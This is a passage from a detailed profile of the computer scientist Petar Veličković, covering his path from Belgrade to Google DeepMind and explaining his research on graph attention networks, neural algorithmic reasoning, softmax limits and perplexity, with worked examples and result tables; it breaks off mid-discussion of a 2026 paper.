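# Petar Veličković: career, research and teaching

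## Education and career, from Belgrade to Google DeepMind

Petar Veličković is a computer scientist from Belgrade who studies how neural networks can learn from connected data and how far they can learn to carry out algorithms. He is a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and an Affiliated Lecturer at the University of Cambridge, where he took his bachelor's degree and doctorate. KIT's *Scientific Program*, the speaker list for a summer school that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology held in September 2026, gives both titles.

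An algorithm is a list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as sorting names or finding the shortest route between two towns. A programmer writes those steps in advance, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from examples. The network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where w₁, …, wₙ are weights, b is a constant and σ is a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights and constants little by little until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on the training examples.

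In mathematics, a graph is a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as road segments joined at junctions or atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. A road segment might start with only its own traffic speed. After one update, its numbers also reflect traffic on the adjoining segments, and after two, traffic one junction further away.

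### Belgrade, competitive programming and Cambridge

Veličković grew up in Belgrade and attended one of Serbia's mathematics-oriented high schools. In a 2023 podcast interview, What's AI's *Google Maps Travel Time Prediction Algorithm & AI Research at Google Deepmind*, he recalled that students in his region mostly met computing through competitive programming. These contests require programs to give correct answers within fixed time and memory limits, so contestants learn classical algorithms thoroughly and learn to write them quickly. He told Zeta Alpha in August 2022 that for a long time this was what computer science meant to him, and that he expected to become a software engineer.

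He then won a fully funded place to study computer science at Trinity College, Cambridge, as he said in The Recursive's *DeepMind's Petar Veličković Talks About the Potential of AI in the Balkans*. He completed the degree in 2015. Cambridge brought regular offers of internships and research placements. He said that equally strong students in Eastern Europe get fewer offers and may come to feel less worthy of them.

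In 2013 Veličković interned at Microsoft's development centre in Serbia, in a team of four that built a prototype tool for stress-testing software. He wrote the whole implementation and presented the results to test leads in the United States. The following summer he worked under Simon Moore in Cambridge's Computer Architecture Group, on debugging and tracing tools for CHERI, a project to build memory protection into processor hardware. In 2015 he interned as a software developer at the trading firm Jane Street, working on trading systems and the firm's standard library for the programming language OCaml. The dates come from his Cambridge home page, *Petar Veličković*, which has no entries after late 2018.

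On the podcast he described these jobs as a progression. Software engineering was interesting but not where his interests lay, research meant working on problems that nobody had solved, and he learned from the hardware work that he was "not that talented in hardware". The dated list doesn't quite fit this order, because his software job at Jane Street came after the hardware research, in the year he graduated.

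He also stayed involved in programming contests. From 2014 to 2018 he sat on the committee that runs Serbia's informatics competitions and picks the country's team for the international olympiad. In 2017 he coached Cambridge's teams for the ACM-ICPC, the main programming contest between universities. One of those teams won the Northwestern European regional that year and came 31st at the 2018 world finals in Beijing.

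### The final-year project

Veličković changed fields through a project for his bachelor's degree. He wanted to work in bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, because he had heard that it was full of classical algorithms. Pietro Liò, the Cambridge professor who supervised the project and later his doctorate, told him not to bother. Liò said that machine learning was taking over computational biology and that Veličković should learn it.

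He took the advice and spent the year on a machine learning project. He told Zeta Alpha that machine learning appealed to him as a natural next step from programming machines to do things, because he could now program a machine to learn how to do them by itself.

The earliest paper on his list, published with Liò in 2015, concerns multiplex networks, in which the same nodes appear in several layers with a different kind of link in each. For example, the same people might be linked by friendship in one layer and by a shared workplace in another. The paper uses a hidden Markov model rather than a neural network. This statistical technique infers a chain of unseen states from the measurements each state tends to produce. Veličković and Liò adapted the model to several types of molecular data at once, and in 2016 released a software library for it called muxstep. With three fellow students, Veličković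 also used layered networks in Viral, a program that simulates epidemics and other spreading processes and began as an entry at a Cambridge hackathon.

Veličković had to teach himself deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. When he began his doctorate in early 2016, he believed that everyone wrote neural networks in C++ and programmed the training procedure by hand. A master's student told him about online courses and TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks. He told What's AI that he learned the subject in "a two week Udacity sprint".

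### The doctorate: Cambridge, Nokia Bell Labs and Montréal

By the end of the year, Veličković had developed the X-CNN with Duo Wang, Nicholas Lane and Liò. It is a neural network for data of several kinds, or modalities. It processes each modality in its own stream, and the streams exchange intermediate results, whereas the usual practice was to merge them only near the end. The network can therefore exploit a correlation between two modalities early, with far fewer weights than if every unit were connected to every other. A related design, the X-LSTM, does the same for sequences of measurements over time. Veličković and his co-authors used it on health data to predict whether people would meet a weight goal. Both designs did better than their conventional counterparts, especially when there were few training examples or parts of the input were missing.

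In 2016 Veličković joined Lane at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecommunications company's research arm, as a research associate. They continued to collaborate after the placement, and by late 2018 Veličković counted four papers from their work together. Besides the two cross-modal designs, they wrote about analysing health data from very large numbers of users without compromising their privacy, and about making neural networks robust to differences between individual phones or wearable sensors.

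Veličković also continued to work on biology, through research on antibodies. Only some of an antibody's amino acids bind to its target. These make up its paratope, and identifying them helps in designing new antibodies. Parapred, published in 2018, is a neural network that predicts the paratope. Its first author was Edgaras Liberis, whose master's-level project on the problem Veličković had helped to supervise. Andreea Deac, another of Veličković's project students, followed it with a version that uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input.

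Veličković made his name with work from two stays at Mila, the Montréal institute led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In the summer of 2017 he worked there with Adriana Romero and Bengio on networks for graph-structured data. This led to the graph attention network, a graph neural network that learns how much weight each node should give each of its neighbours. He also contributed to a project on dividing the surface of the brain into regions. In 2018 he returned to work with Devon Hjelm and Bengio on Deep Graph Infomax, a method for training graph neural networks without labelled examples. He later wrote that his thesis would probably have lacked its last chapter without the colleagues who stayed up with him in the lab before the deadline.

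Veličković made two stays in Montréal as a Cambridge doctoral student, and they have been described in different ways. He called himself a "visiting researcher" on his Cambridge page and spoke of "my internships" to Zeta Alpha. Mila used the term "research placements" in a biography it published towards the end of his doctorate.

Veličković told Zeta Alpha that building models over arbitrary graphs "aligned quite well" with the graph algorithms he had started out with in contests.

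### The thesis

Veličković's doctorate took three years. His thesis, *The resurgence of structure in deep neural networks*, is dated 15 January 2019 and makes a single argument about where deep learning had fallen short. Early researchers in artificial intelligence tried to write down rules, Veličković (2019) recalled, but the rules failed on real data. He gives the example of the letter A, which people recognise in almost any typeface. Nobody can easily write rules about individual pixels that identify every A, and a small shift or rotation of the image may make such rules fail. Deep networks avoided this problem by learning from examples which features matter.

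The networks had done best where labelled examples were abundant and the data had a simple layout, such as the grid of pixels in an image or the sequence of words in a text. A network with millions of adjustable weights can overfit, which means it memorises a small training set and then fails on anything new. When data had a more complicated structure, researchers commonly discarded the structure and collected more examples. Often they could not collect more, because the data might be medical images that only an expert can label pixel by pixel, or records of a genetic disease so rare that there are no further cases to find. Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the task will be, so nobody knows which labels to gather.

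Veličković's remedy was to put some hard-coding back through *structural* inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes the learning procedure prefer some settings of a network's weights to others that may fit the training examples equally well. A structural one builds what is already known about the data's structure into the network or its training procedure. If the data form a graph, for example, the network should pass information along the graph's edges rather than have to discover from examples which items are related. He called this a "meet-in-the-middle" approach, halfway between the old rule-based artificial intelligence and modern deep learning.

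He pursued it through three questions. The X-CNN and X-LSTM address whether a network for several modalities can gain from mixing them early, particularly when data are sparse. Graph attention networks address what properties a graph version of the convolution should have, and whether a single design can have all of them. A convolution is the operation by which image networks apply one small filter across a whole picture. Deep Graph Infomax addresses whether graph neural networks can learn something useful without labels.

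Those four papers, all with Veličković as first author, carry the thesis. It draws on four more in which others led:

- XFlow, by Cătălina Cangea, which extends the exchange between streams to sound and video;
- a procedure by Laurynas Karazija for choosing automatically where the streams of an X-CNN should connect;
- the brain-surface study from Mila, led by Guillem Cucurull, on which Veličković advised;
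- Deac's attention-based work on antibodies.

The papers by Cangea, Karazija and Deac came from student projects Veličković supervised or co-supervised. The eight do not include the multiplex network papers or Parapred.

The evidence fits Veličković's claim because he limited it to tasks with scarce data, missing inputs or irregular connections. In each case, the design with built-in structure beat or matched conventional methods. He granted that ordinary deep networks "typically dominate" where datasets are large and their structure is simple. He also listed parallel efforts in physics simulation, in answering questions about images and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. In his closing chapter, he identified reinforcement learning as a direction for his own future work.

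### DeepMind

Veličković already knew he was going to DeepMind when he wrote the acknowledgements. He thanked Raia Hadsell there for her interest in his work and looked forward to working with her "for years to come". He also credited Jovana Mitrović and Irina Higgins with guiding him through the process of becoming a research scientist.

Veličković had wanted to join DeepMind since around the start of his doctorate. When he was an undergraduate, people had cited the board game Go as clear evidence of deep learning's limits. Then, in early 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in a challenge match, and Veličković lost several nights' sleep watching. In AI Singapore's *The virtuous cycle of AI research*, a repost of an interview from 2022, he said that from then on he thought of DeepMind as "a company that could make seemingly impossible things happen" and worked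 towards joining it. He was speaking in hindsight and as an employee, so he may have simplified his motives, but his Cambridge page lists a talk on AlphaGo that he gave in London in August 2016, so he was at least enthusiastic at the time.

He started as a research scientist in 2019, shortly after submitting his thesis. He told What's AI that, by his estimate, about 80 per cent of what the job interviews tested was skills that a doctorate teaches, such as comparing methods and responding on the spot to a new problem on a whiteboard. The rest was mathematics, statistics and computer science fundamentals, along with coding exercises like those given to software engineers, for which years of contests had prepared him.

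His later promotions can be dated only by when each new title appears. He was a senior research scientist by 25 March 2021, when he gave the seminar that NAVER LABS Europe announced as *A tale of three implicit planners and the XLVIN agent* (2021). He was a Staff Research Scientist by 31 August 2022, the day of the Zeta Alpha interview. He was a Senior Staff Research Scientist by February 2025, the date of the speaker sheet for CPHC's *UK Computing Summit 2025* (2025), a meeting of British heads of computing departments. The caption beside his biography on that sheet, however, gives his title as "Senior Research Scientist".

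Undated profiles are not a reliable guide to his rank. His employer's page, Google Research's *Petar Veličković*, still lists him as a Research Scientist, while Clare Hall's *Petar Veličković* lists him as a Staff Research Scientist. Clare Hall is the Cambridge college where he is an Associate. The Karlsruhe programme of September 2026 lists the same job title for him as the 2025 speaker sheet, and no change of post had been reported by early December.

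## Neural networks that learn from graphs

Image networks depend on a regular layout. Every pixel away from the border has eight neighbours in the same positions, so a convolution can learn one weight for the pixel above and another for the pixel to the left, and reuse them across the whole picture. In a graph, one node may have two neighbours and another two hundred, and those neighbours have no fixed positions such as above or left. A graph convolution therefore needs another way to decide how much weight each neighbour gets.

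Thomas Kipf and Max Welling's graph convolutional network, published shortly before Veličković's first stay at Mila, takes its rule from the links alone. Let hᵢ be the list of numbers (features) at node i and W a matrix of learned weights. Let dᵢ be the number of links at node i, counting one extra link from the node to itself. Each layer of the network computes

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ W hⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

where j runs over node i and its neighbours, and σ is a fixed function. Training changes W but has no effect on the factor 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). If dᵢ is 3, a neighbour with dⱼ = 3 gets a factor of 1/3 and a neighbour with dⱼ = 12 gets 1/6, whatever their features are. In a network of papers joined by citations, a paper with many links always counts for less than one with few, even if it is the more relevant of the two.

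### Graph attention networks

In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed factor with one that the network computes from the features. They presented it in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The idea came from machine translation, where networks already used attention on the words of a sentence. Each node in a graph attention network draws only on itself and its neighbours, whereas every word in a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can draw on every other word.

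A layer first multiplies every node's features by the same learned matrix, which gives zᵢ = W hᵢ. It then computes a score for each neighbour j of node i, and for node i itself:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a · [zᵢ ‖ zⱼ] )

The symbol ‖ joins the two lists end to end. The learned list a has one weight for each entry of the joined list, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

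αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Here k also runs over node i and its neighbours. The node's new features are the weighted sum of the transformed ones:

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zⱼ )

Suppose the scores are 0 for the node itself and ln 2 and ln 5 for its two neighbours. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 5, which add up to 8, so the weights are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. If the transformed features are the single numbers 8, 4 and 0, in the same order, the weighted sum before applying σ is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A plain average would give 4. The weighted sum is lower because the neighbour with the highest score has the value 0.

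Training was more stable when each layer ran this calculation several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own W and a. Each layer joins its heads' outputs end to end, except the last layer, which averages them. In the network for the smaller citation tests, the first layer had eight heads with eight features each, so it produced 64 numbers for every node.

All links share the same W and a, so a trained network can run on a graph that was not in its training data. The amount of computation grows with the number of nodes and links, much as it does for a graph convolution.

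### The original tests

Three of the four tests used citation networks called Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Each node is a paper, its features record which words the paper contains, and the neural network has to predict the paper's topic. Veličković and his co-authors trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows the share of test papers that each kind of neural network classified correctly. The graph convolution is a version with 64 intermediate features, the same number as the attention network.

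| Data | Papers | Network that ignores links | Graph convolution | Graph attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 55.1% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 46.5% | 70.9% | 72.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 71.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

These were among the best results of 2017, but most of the improvement comes from using the links at all. Attention adds 1.6 percentage points on Cora and Citeseer, or 16 papers out of 1,000, and nothing on Pubmed. The scores are averages over 100 training runs, so a lucky start has little effect on them, but they could still depend on which papers were used for training and testing.

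The fourth test used 24 graphs of interacting proteins, one for each of 24 human tissues. The network had to predict which of 121 labels for biological roles applied to each protein in two tissues left out of its training. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels found, and is 1 for a perfect result. The best earlier method, GraphSAGE, had reached 0.612, and Veličković and colleagues raised that to 0.768 by changing its architecture. Their own network scored 0.973.

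Attention accounts for only a small part of that lead. The same network with equal weights for all neighbours scored 0.934, so attention contributed about 0.04. The rest came from other design differences, such as using all of each node's neighbours, where GraphSAGE uses only a fixed-size sample. The comparison with equal weights is the most informative of the original experiments because nothing else about the network changed.

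### A fixed ranking, and GATv2

The scoring formula turned out to be more limited than it looked. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that within one head it ranks neighbours in the same order for every node. The proof takes a few lines. Split the list a into two halves, a₁ and a₂, so that the score becomes

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a₁ · zᵢ + a₂ · zⱼ )

For a given node i, the first term is the same for all its neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest a₂ · zⱼ always gets the largest weight. Node i can affect how large that weight is, but not which neighbour gets it. Brody, Alon and Yahav call this static attention. In dynamic attention, each node can have its own ranking.

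Their repair, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU( W [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ] )

LeakyReLU now acts on a mixture of both nodes' features before the vector a reduces them to one number, so the score no longer splits into a separate part for each node. The formula amounts to a two-layer neural network, which can approximate any reasonable scoring rule if it is large enough. The amount of computation grows at the same rate as before.

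Brody, Alon and Yahav built a simple lookup task to show the difference. Each node in one group carries a letter and a number, and each node in a second group carries only a letter. Each node in the second group must output the number that goes with its letter, so each has to single out a different node in the first group. The original network with one head could not learn even the training examples. With eight heads it learned them but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 letters.

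That result shows that the limit is real, though the task was designed to expose it. GATv2 also did better than the original overall on existing benchmarks, but usually by less. In predicting 13 properties of molecules, its error was 11.5 per cent lower on average. Nearly half of that reduction came from one property, on which the original did unusually badly, and GATv2 did worse than the original on another. Networks without attention did better than both on some tests, including those on predicting missing links.

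Brody and colleagues report that Veličković accepted the point on Twitter. He said he had designed the original for the small datasets of 2017, which networks overfit easily and in which some nodes may matter more to all the others. He agreed that harder benchmarks may need stronger attention. A more expressive network can also do worse on a simple task, because it has more ways to overfit. Veličković later used GATv2 himself in the football project described below.

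### Learning without labels

Most graphs come without labels. *Deep Graph Infomax* (Veličković, Fedus and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train a network without them, by having it distinguish the real graph from a scrambled copy.

A graph network first computes features for every node, which reflect the node and its surroundings. The average of these features, passed through a fixed function, summarizes the whole graph. For the citation networks, the scrambled copy keeps all the links but shuffles the original features among the nodes, so a paper on genetics may end up among papers on robotics. The same network processes the copy. A scoring function takes one node's features and the summary of the real graph, and estimates the probability that the node came from the real graph. Training raises that probability for real nodes and lowers it for scrambled ones. This requires features that tie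 a node to the graph as a whole.

The method uses labels only afterwards, to train a simple classifier to predict topics from the finished features. The classifier's accuracy was 82.3 per cent on Cora and 71.8 per cent on Citeseer, slightly better than the 81.5 and 70.3 per cent that Kipf and Welling had reported for a graph convolutional network trained with labels throughout. On Pubmed it was less accurate, at 76.8 against 79.0 per cent. On the protein graphs it did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.638 against 0.969 for a related network trained with labels. Veličković and colleagues attributed the gap to the data, in which more than 40 per cent of the proteins have no feature information.

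They also tested an untrained network with random weights. On Cora it reached 69.3 per cent, so training added 13 points. On a large graph of Reddit posts it scored 0.933, compared with 0.940 for the trained network. Nearly all of the performance on Reddit came from averaging over neighbours, which the network does even without training.

### Arrival times in Google Maps

At DeepMind, Veličković worked on graph networks for Google Maps. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that estimates how long a route will take. The paper was presented at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

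The system divides roads into segments of roughly 50 to 100 metres and groups about 20 connected segments into a stretch that drivers commonly follow. Each segment is a node, and edges join segments that meet. The network receives recent speeds, typical speeds for that time of the week, and the length and type of each segment. It sums the information from neighbouring segments and does not use attention. It predicts how long the stretch will take a driver who enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. For a long route, the system adds up the predicted times for its stretches in order. If the first takes eight minutes, the system estimates the second by interpolating between the predictions for now and for ten minutes ahead.

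Google deployed the system worldwide. In Sydney it made over 40 per cent fewer badly wrong estimates than the previous system, which used simple statistical models of single segments. The paper does not disclose how large an error had to be to count, so the figure can't be converted into minutes. The figure does show that the new system worked better in actual use, and few papers on graph networks have such evidence.

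It does not show that the graph was responsible. That requires a comparison with a neural network that received the same segments as an unordered collection, without their links. During one week in January 2021, the root mean squared error for whole trips in New York, a measure that gives large errors extra weight, was 130.1 seconds for a method that used only current speeds, 119.8 seconds for the network without links and 118.6 seconds for the graph network. The links also reduced the error in Los Angeles, Tokyo and Singapore, by less than a second in each city. The gain was consistent but small, perhaps because a stretch of road is often mostly just a chain of segments.

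Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also tried Deep Graph Infomax as an extra training signal. It reduced the error for single stretches of road in all four cities, but by at most 0.23 seconds, which they considered too little to justify the extra resources needed to run it in production. Veličković is the last of the paper's 17 authors and one of four whose e-mail addresses it gives. The order of names doesn't show who did which part of the work.

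### Patterns for mathematicians

In December 2021 Veličković and other DeepMind researchers published a paper in *Nature* with Marc Lackenby and András Juhász of Oxford and Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney. Their method starts when a mathematician suspects that one quantity depends on another. The team computes many examples and trains a network to predict one quantity from the other. If the network does much better than guessing, the two are probably related. The researchers then measure which inputs affect the predictions most, and the mathematicians use the results to formulate a precise statement and try to prove it.

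Lackenby and Juhász worked on knots, which in mathematics are closed loops tangled in space. With the networks' help, they found a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number calculated using algebra, and proved a theorem relating the two.

Williamson's problem concerned permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Certain pairs of permutations define both a graph and a polynomial, and an old conjecture holds that the graph alone determines the polynomial. The team trained a graph neural network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then used the parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions to find a formula. DeepMind (2021) announced this as a new formula for a conjecture that had been open for decades. The team proved that the formula works for a particular way of dividing the graph, and conjectured that it works for every division of a certain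 kind. A proof of that would settle the original conjecture, which remained open. The *Nature* paper credits Veličković with designing the model for this part, and names him, Alex Davies of DeepMind and Williamson as the discoverers of the results.

A proof holds however mathematicians came upon the statement, so the results didn't depend on a test score. It is harder to judge how often the method works from two successes, both on problems where a computer can generate plenty of examples. No one can tell whether the mathematicians would have found the same patterns unaided. One of them wrote in The Conversation's *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity* that a mathematician's intuition takes thousands of hours to develop and is hard to teach. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *AI can partner up with human intuition to make new discoveries in mathematics* credited the algorithm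 with the "intuition" part of the research, which is too generous because the mathematicians chose where to look and worked out what the clues meant.

The field has since moved well beyond this division of labour. Castelvecchi (May 2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that mathematicians were beginning to see original ideas in the output of language models, including surprising connections between subfields.

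### Corner kicks with Liverpool FC

Veličković's role is clearest in TacticAI, a system for analysing corner kicks in football. He shares first authorship of the 23-author paper with Zhe Wang and Daniel Hennes. According to the contributions listed in *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023), he and Wang built the core models, and he helped design the study with football experts and analyse its results.

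Each corner kick becomes a graph of 22 players, with an edge between every pair. Each node holds a player's position, velocity, height and weight at the moment of the kick, and whether the player has the ball. Each edge records whether the two players are teammates or opponents. Four layers based on GATv2 process the graph, and the design also accounts for the pitch's symmetry. Liverpool supplied the data, which came to 7,176 usable Premier League corners. A more general network without attention overfitted slightly on this amount of data.

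The first task is to predict who will touch the ball first. The correct player was among the system's top three candidates 78 per cent of the time. Predicting whether the attackers would get a shot was harder, and a direct attempt had an F1 score of only 0.52. The team then split the question in two:

P(shot) = Σᵢ P(shot | player i receives the ball) × P(player i receives the ball)

This raised the score to 0.68, and to 0.71 with symmetry built in, according to the journal version of *TacticAI*, published in March 2024. The team had assigned corners to the training and test sets at random, so the same clubs and their routines could appear in both. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in another league or a later season.

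TacticAI can also suggest new positions and velocities for one team's players, to make a shot more or less likely. Five people at Liverpool (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) judged 50 of these suggestions. For 45 of them, a majority considered the suggestion an improvement on what the players had done. The raters also had trouble telling generated set-ups from real ones.

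Nobody tried the suggested defensive changes in a match as part of the study, so it is unknown whether they would prevent goals. The closest measure of their effect comes from the system's own shot predictor. For 100 corners that had led to a dangerous shot, the changes lowered the average predicted probability of a shot from 0.75 to 0.69. This modest reduction assumes that the attackers would not respond to the changes, since Wang and colleagues adjusted only one team at a time.

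## Training networks to follow algorithms, and where they fail

The Google Maps and football systems learned to predict outcomes from past examples. Veličković has also studied whether a neural network can learn a known procedure and carry it out correctly on inputs much larger than those it trained on. This requires out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on inputs unlike the training examples. A correct sorting program generalises this way automatically, because the same steps work on ten numbers or a million.

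### Neural algorithmic reasoning

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), Veličković and his DeepMind colleague Charles Blundell used the title phrase to mean building neural networks that can execute algorithms. They noted that an undergraduate textbook covers fewer than 60 algorithms, and that a subset of these can serve a software engineer for a whole career. They argued that the same small set could help with one of the hardest problems in deep learning, getting networks to work in new situations. A single algorithm can also serve unrelated purposes. For example, the same control algorithm can run a microwave oven and, slightly adjusted, a pacemaker.

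Algorithms also come with guarantees. A sorting algorithm takes a finite list of integers of any length and returns the same integers in ascending order. A neural network that has learned to sort has no such guarantee, even for lists of a length it has already handled.

Real problems rarely come in the form that algorithms require. Veličković and Blundell give the example of T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, who studied bottlenecks in railway networks in 1955. Harris and Ross gave each stretch of track a single number for its capacity, which turned the question into a well-defined graph problem and led to decades of research, but they admitted that estimating those capacities was largely a matter of judgement. An algorithm can solve the simplified problem perfectly and still give a useless answer about the railway. Having a neural network estimate the capacities doesn't remove this difficulty,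 because the algorithm still receives one number per stretch of track and treats it as exact.

Veličković and Blundell proposed replacing the algorithm with a network that imitates it. Their design has an encoder f, which turns the input into long lists of numbers, a processor P, which works on those lists, and a decoder g, which turns the result into an answer. For route planning, training would go in two stages:

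1. Generate artificial road maps x̄ with an exact length for each road, and run Dijkstra's algorithm A, a standard method for finding shortest paths, on each. Train all three parts until g(P(f(x̄))) is close to A(x̄), with P imitating the algorithm's individual steps.
2. Keep P fixed and replace f and g with a new encoder and decoder. Train these two on raw traffic data and actual fastest routes.

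The processor now applies what it learned from Dijkstra's algorithm to data that the algorithm could not take as input. The new encoder can also pass on much more information about each road than a single number.

In 2021 the main evidence came from XLVIN, a reinforcement learning system that Veličković had built with Deac and others. It imitates value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best course of action but needs information about the environment that is usually hidden. XLVIN needed less data to learn than conventional methods did. It also compared well with a method that fed its estimates straight into value iteration and whose performance dropped when data were scarce.

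Veličković and Blundell contrasted this approach with training a network to call existing algorithms as external tools. They thought tools worked well when a known algorithm fitted the problem. An algorithm stored in a network's weights can instead adapt to the data, and a network that learns several algorithms may pick up what they have in common. But tests are the only evidence that a trained network can sort, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with sorting code proved correct, which works on every valid list.

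### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers a common set of such tests. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The team found 94 candidates in the book and kept 30. They left out problems with no known fast solution, tasks with numerical answers, and algorithms that need extra memory as they run, such as merge sort.

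Every task becomes a graph. In sorting, each number in the list is a node, and the network gives its answer by pointing from each node to the one that should come before it. The benchmark also records the algorithm's intermediate states, which the team called hints. Insertion sort, for example, takes the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 through these states:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

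All correct sorting algorithms produce the same final list, so only the hints show which algorithm the network should imitate. During training, the network must predict the hints as well as the answer.

The team trained networks on 1,000 examples of each algorithm with 16 nodes, and tested them on examples with 64. One of the five processors they compared was a message-passing network, which computes a separate message for every pair of nodes. It had an F1 score above 90 per cent for nearly all the algorithms on new inputs with 16 nodes, but averaged 45 per cent with 64 nodes. A pointer graph network, which sends messages only along links that the input or the hints mark as relevant, had the best average with 64 nodes, at 50.84 per cent.

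| Type of algorithm (number) | Graph attention | Message passing | Pointer graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and conquer (1) | 24.4% | 20.3% | 65.2% |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 67.2% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| Geometry (3) | 73.3% | 73.1% | 61.2% |
| Graphs (12) | 46.8% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Greedy (2) | 79.0% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Search (3) | 37.4% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| Sorting (4) | 14.4% | 11.8% | 15.5% |
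| Strings (2) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Average of the eight types | 43.2% | 45.0% | 50.8% |

The averages are a poor guide to which processor is best because they weight each type of algorithm equally. The single divide-and-conquer algorithm carries as much weight as all 12 graph algorithms together, and it accounts for nearly all of the pointer network's lead over message passing. If each of the 30 algorithms counted equally, the lead would shrink from 5.9 points to about 1.3.

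The drop between 16 and 64 nodes is much larger than these differences. It occurred even though the team used the true algorithm's hints to decide how many steps each network should run, which nobody would know in advance for a new problem. The 2022 scores were baselines for other researchers to beat, and they don't show how well the best methods of 2026 perform.

### Why attention spreads out

Veličković later examined one reason why networks may fail on larger inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), which he wrote with Perivolaropoulos, Federico Barbero and Razvan Pascanu, studies softmax, the function that turns scores into weights in Transformers and in his own graph attention network.

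They were interested in sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs no matter how many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals one item, while the average is not sharp because it depends on every item. To find a maximum, attention has to put nearly all its weight on one item.

Suppose that item has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. Its weight among n items is

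e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the weight is 0.91 among 16 items, 0.13 among 1,024 and 0.009 among 16,384. The item has the highest score in all three cases, but in the two larger sets the other items together outweigh it.

In general, if all scores lie between m and M, the largest weight is at most e^(M−m)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Veličković and colleagues then showed that scores in a Transformer do stay within fixed limits no matter how long the input is, because the vocabulary is finite and each layer is a continuous function.

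The theorem doesn't specify how soon this matters, which depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The team measured the gap in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it processed about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of code. The average gap across attention heads was 5.69, and the largest was 14.78. In the most favourable case, where one item has the top score and all others have the bottom one, that item's share of the attention falls below half at about 300 items for a head with the average gap, and at about 2.6 million for a head with the largest gap.

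The team also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384.

As a partial remedy, they proposed adaptive temperature. Softmax can divide all scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into weights, and a lower temperature gives the top score more weight. In the example above, a temperature of ½ doubles the score of 5 to 10, which raises that item's weight among 16,384 items from 0.009 to 0.57. The method measures how widely a head has spread its attention, then uses that measurement to set the temperature with a formula fitted to earlier examples.

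Accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent with 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent with 16,384. A lower temperature can't help much when the wrong item has the top score, because it may give that item even more weight. Using the method in Gemma 2B required further training. The model then did better on nearly all 30 algorithms in a text version of the CLRS benchmark, but worse on a few.

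Veličković and colleagues called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that their theorem still applies to it. They thought it more important to develop networks that don't rely entirely on softmax. Restricting attention to nearby items would avoid the problem. So would using weights that need not sum to one, although such weights make it harder to rank items.

### Misplaced confidence and poor dice

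Two papers from 2026 extend this work on language models. The first concerns perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

−(1/N) Σₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to the correct kth token. Zero is the best possible value.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a model can approach this value on a task it gets wrong. Earlier work had shown that, for a broad class of Transformers, changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes the model's predictions. So if such a model confidently copies some long string of zeros and ones, flipping one bit leaves its predictions almost the same, and it writes the original bit where the flipped one should be. The copy is wrong, but the error is only one term in a long average. If the model gives the correct bit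 a probability of 1 per cent in a 1,000-bit string, and is right and certain about the other 999, the log-perplexity is 4.6/1,000, or 0.0046.

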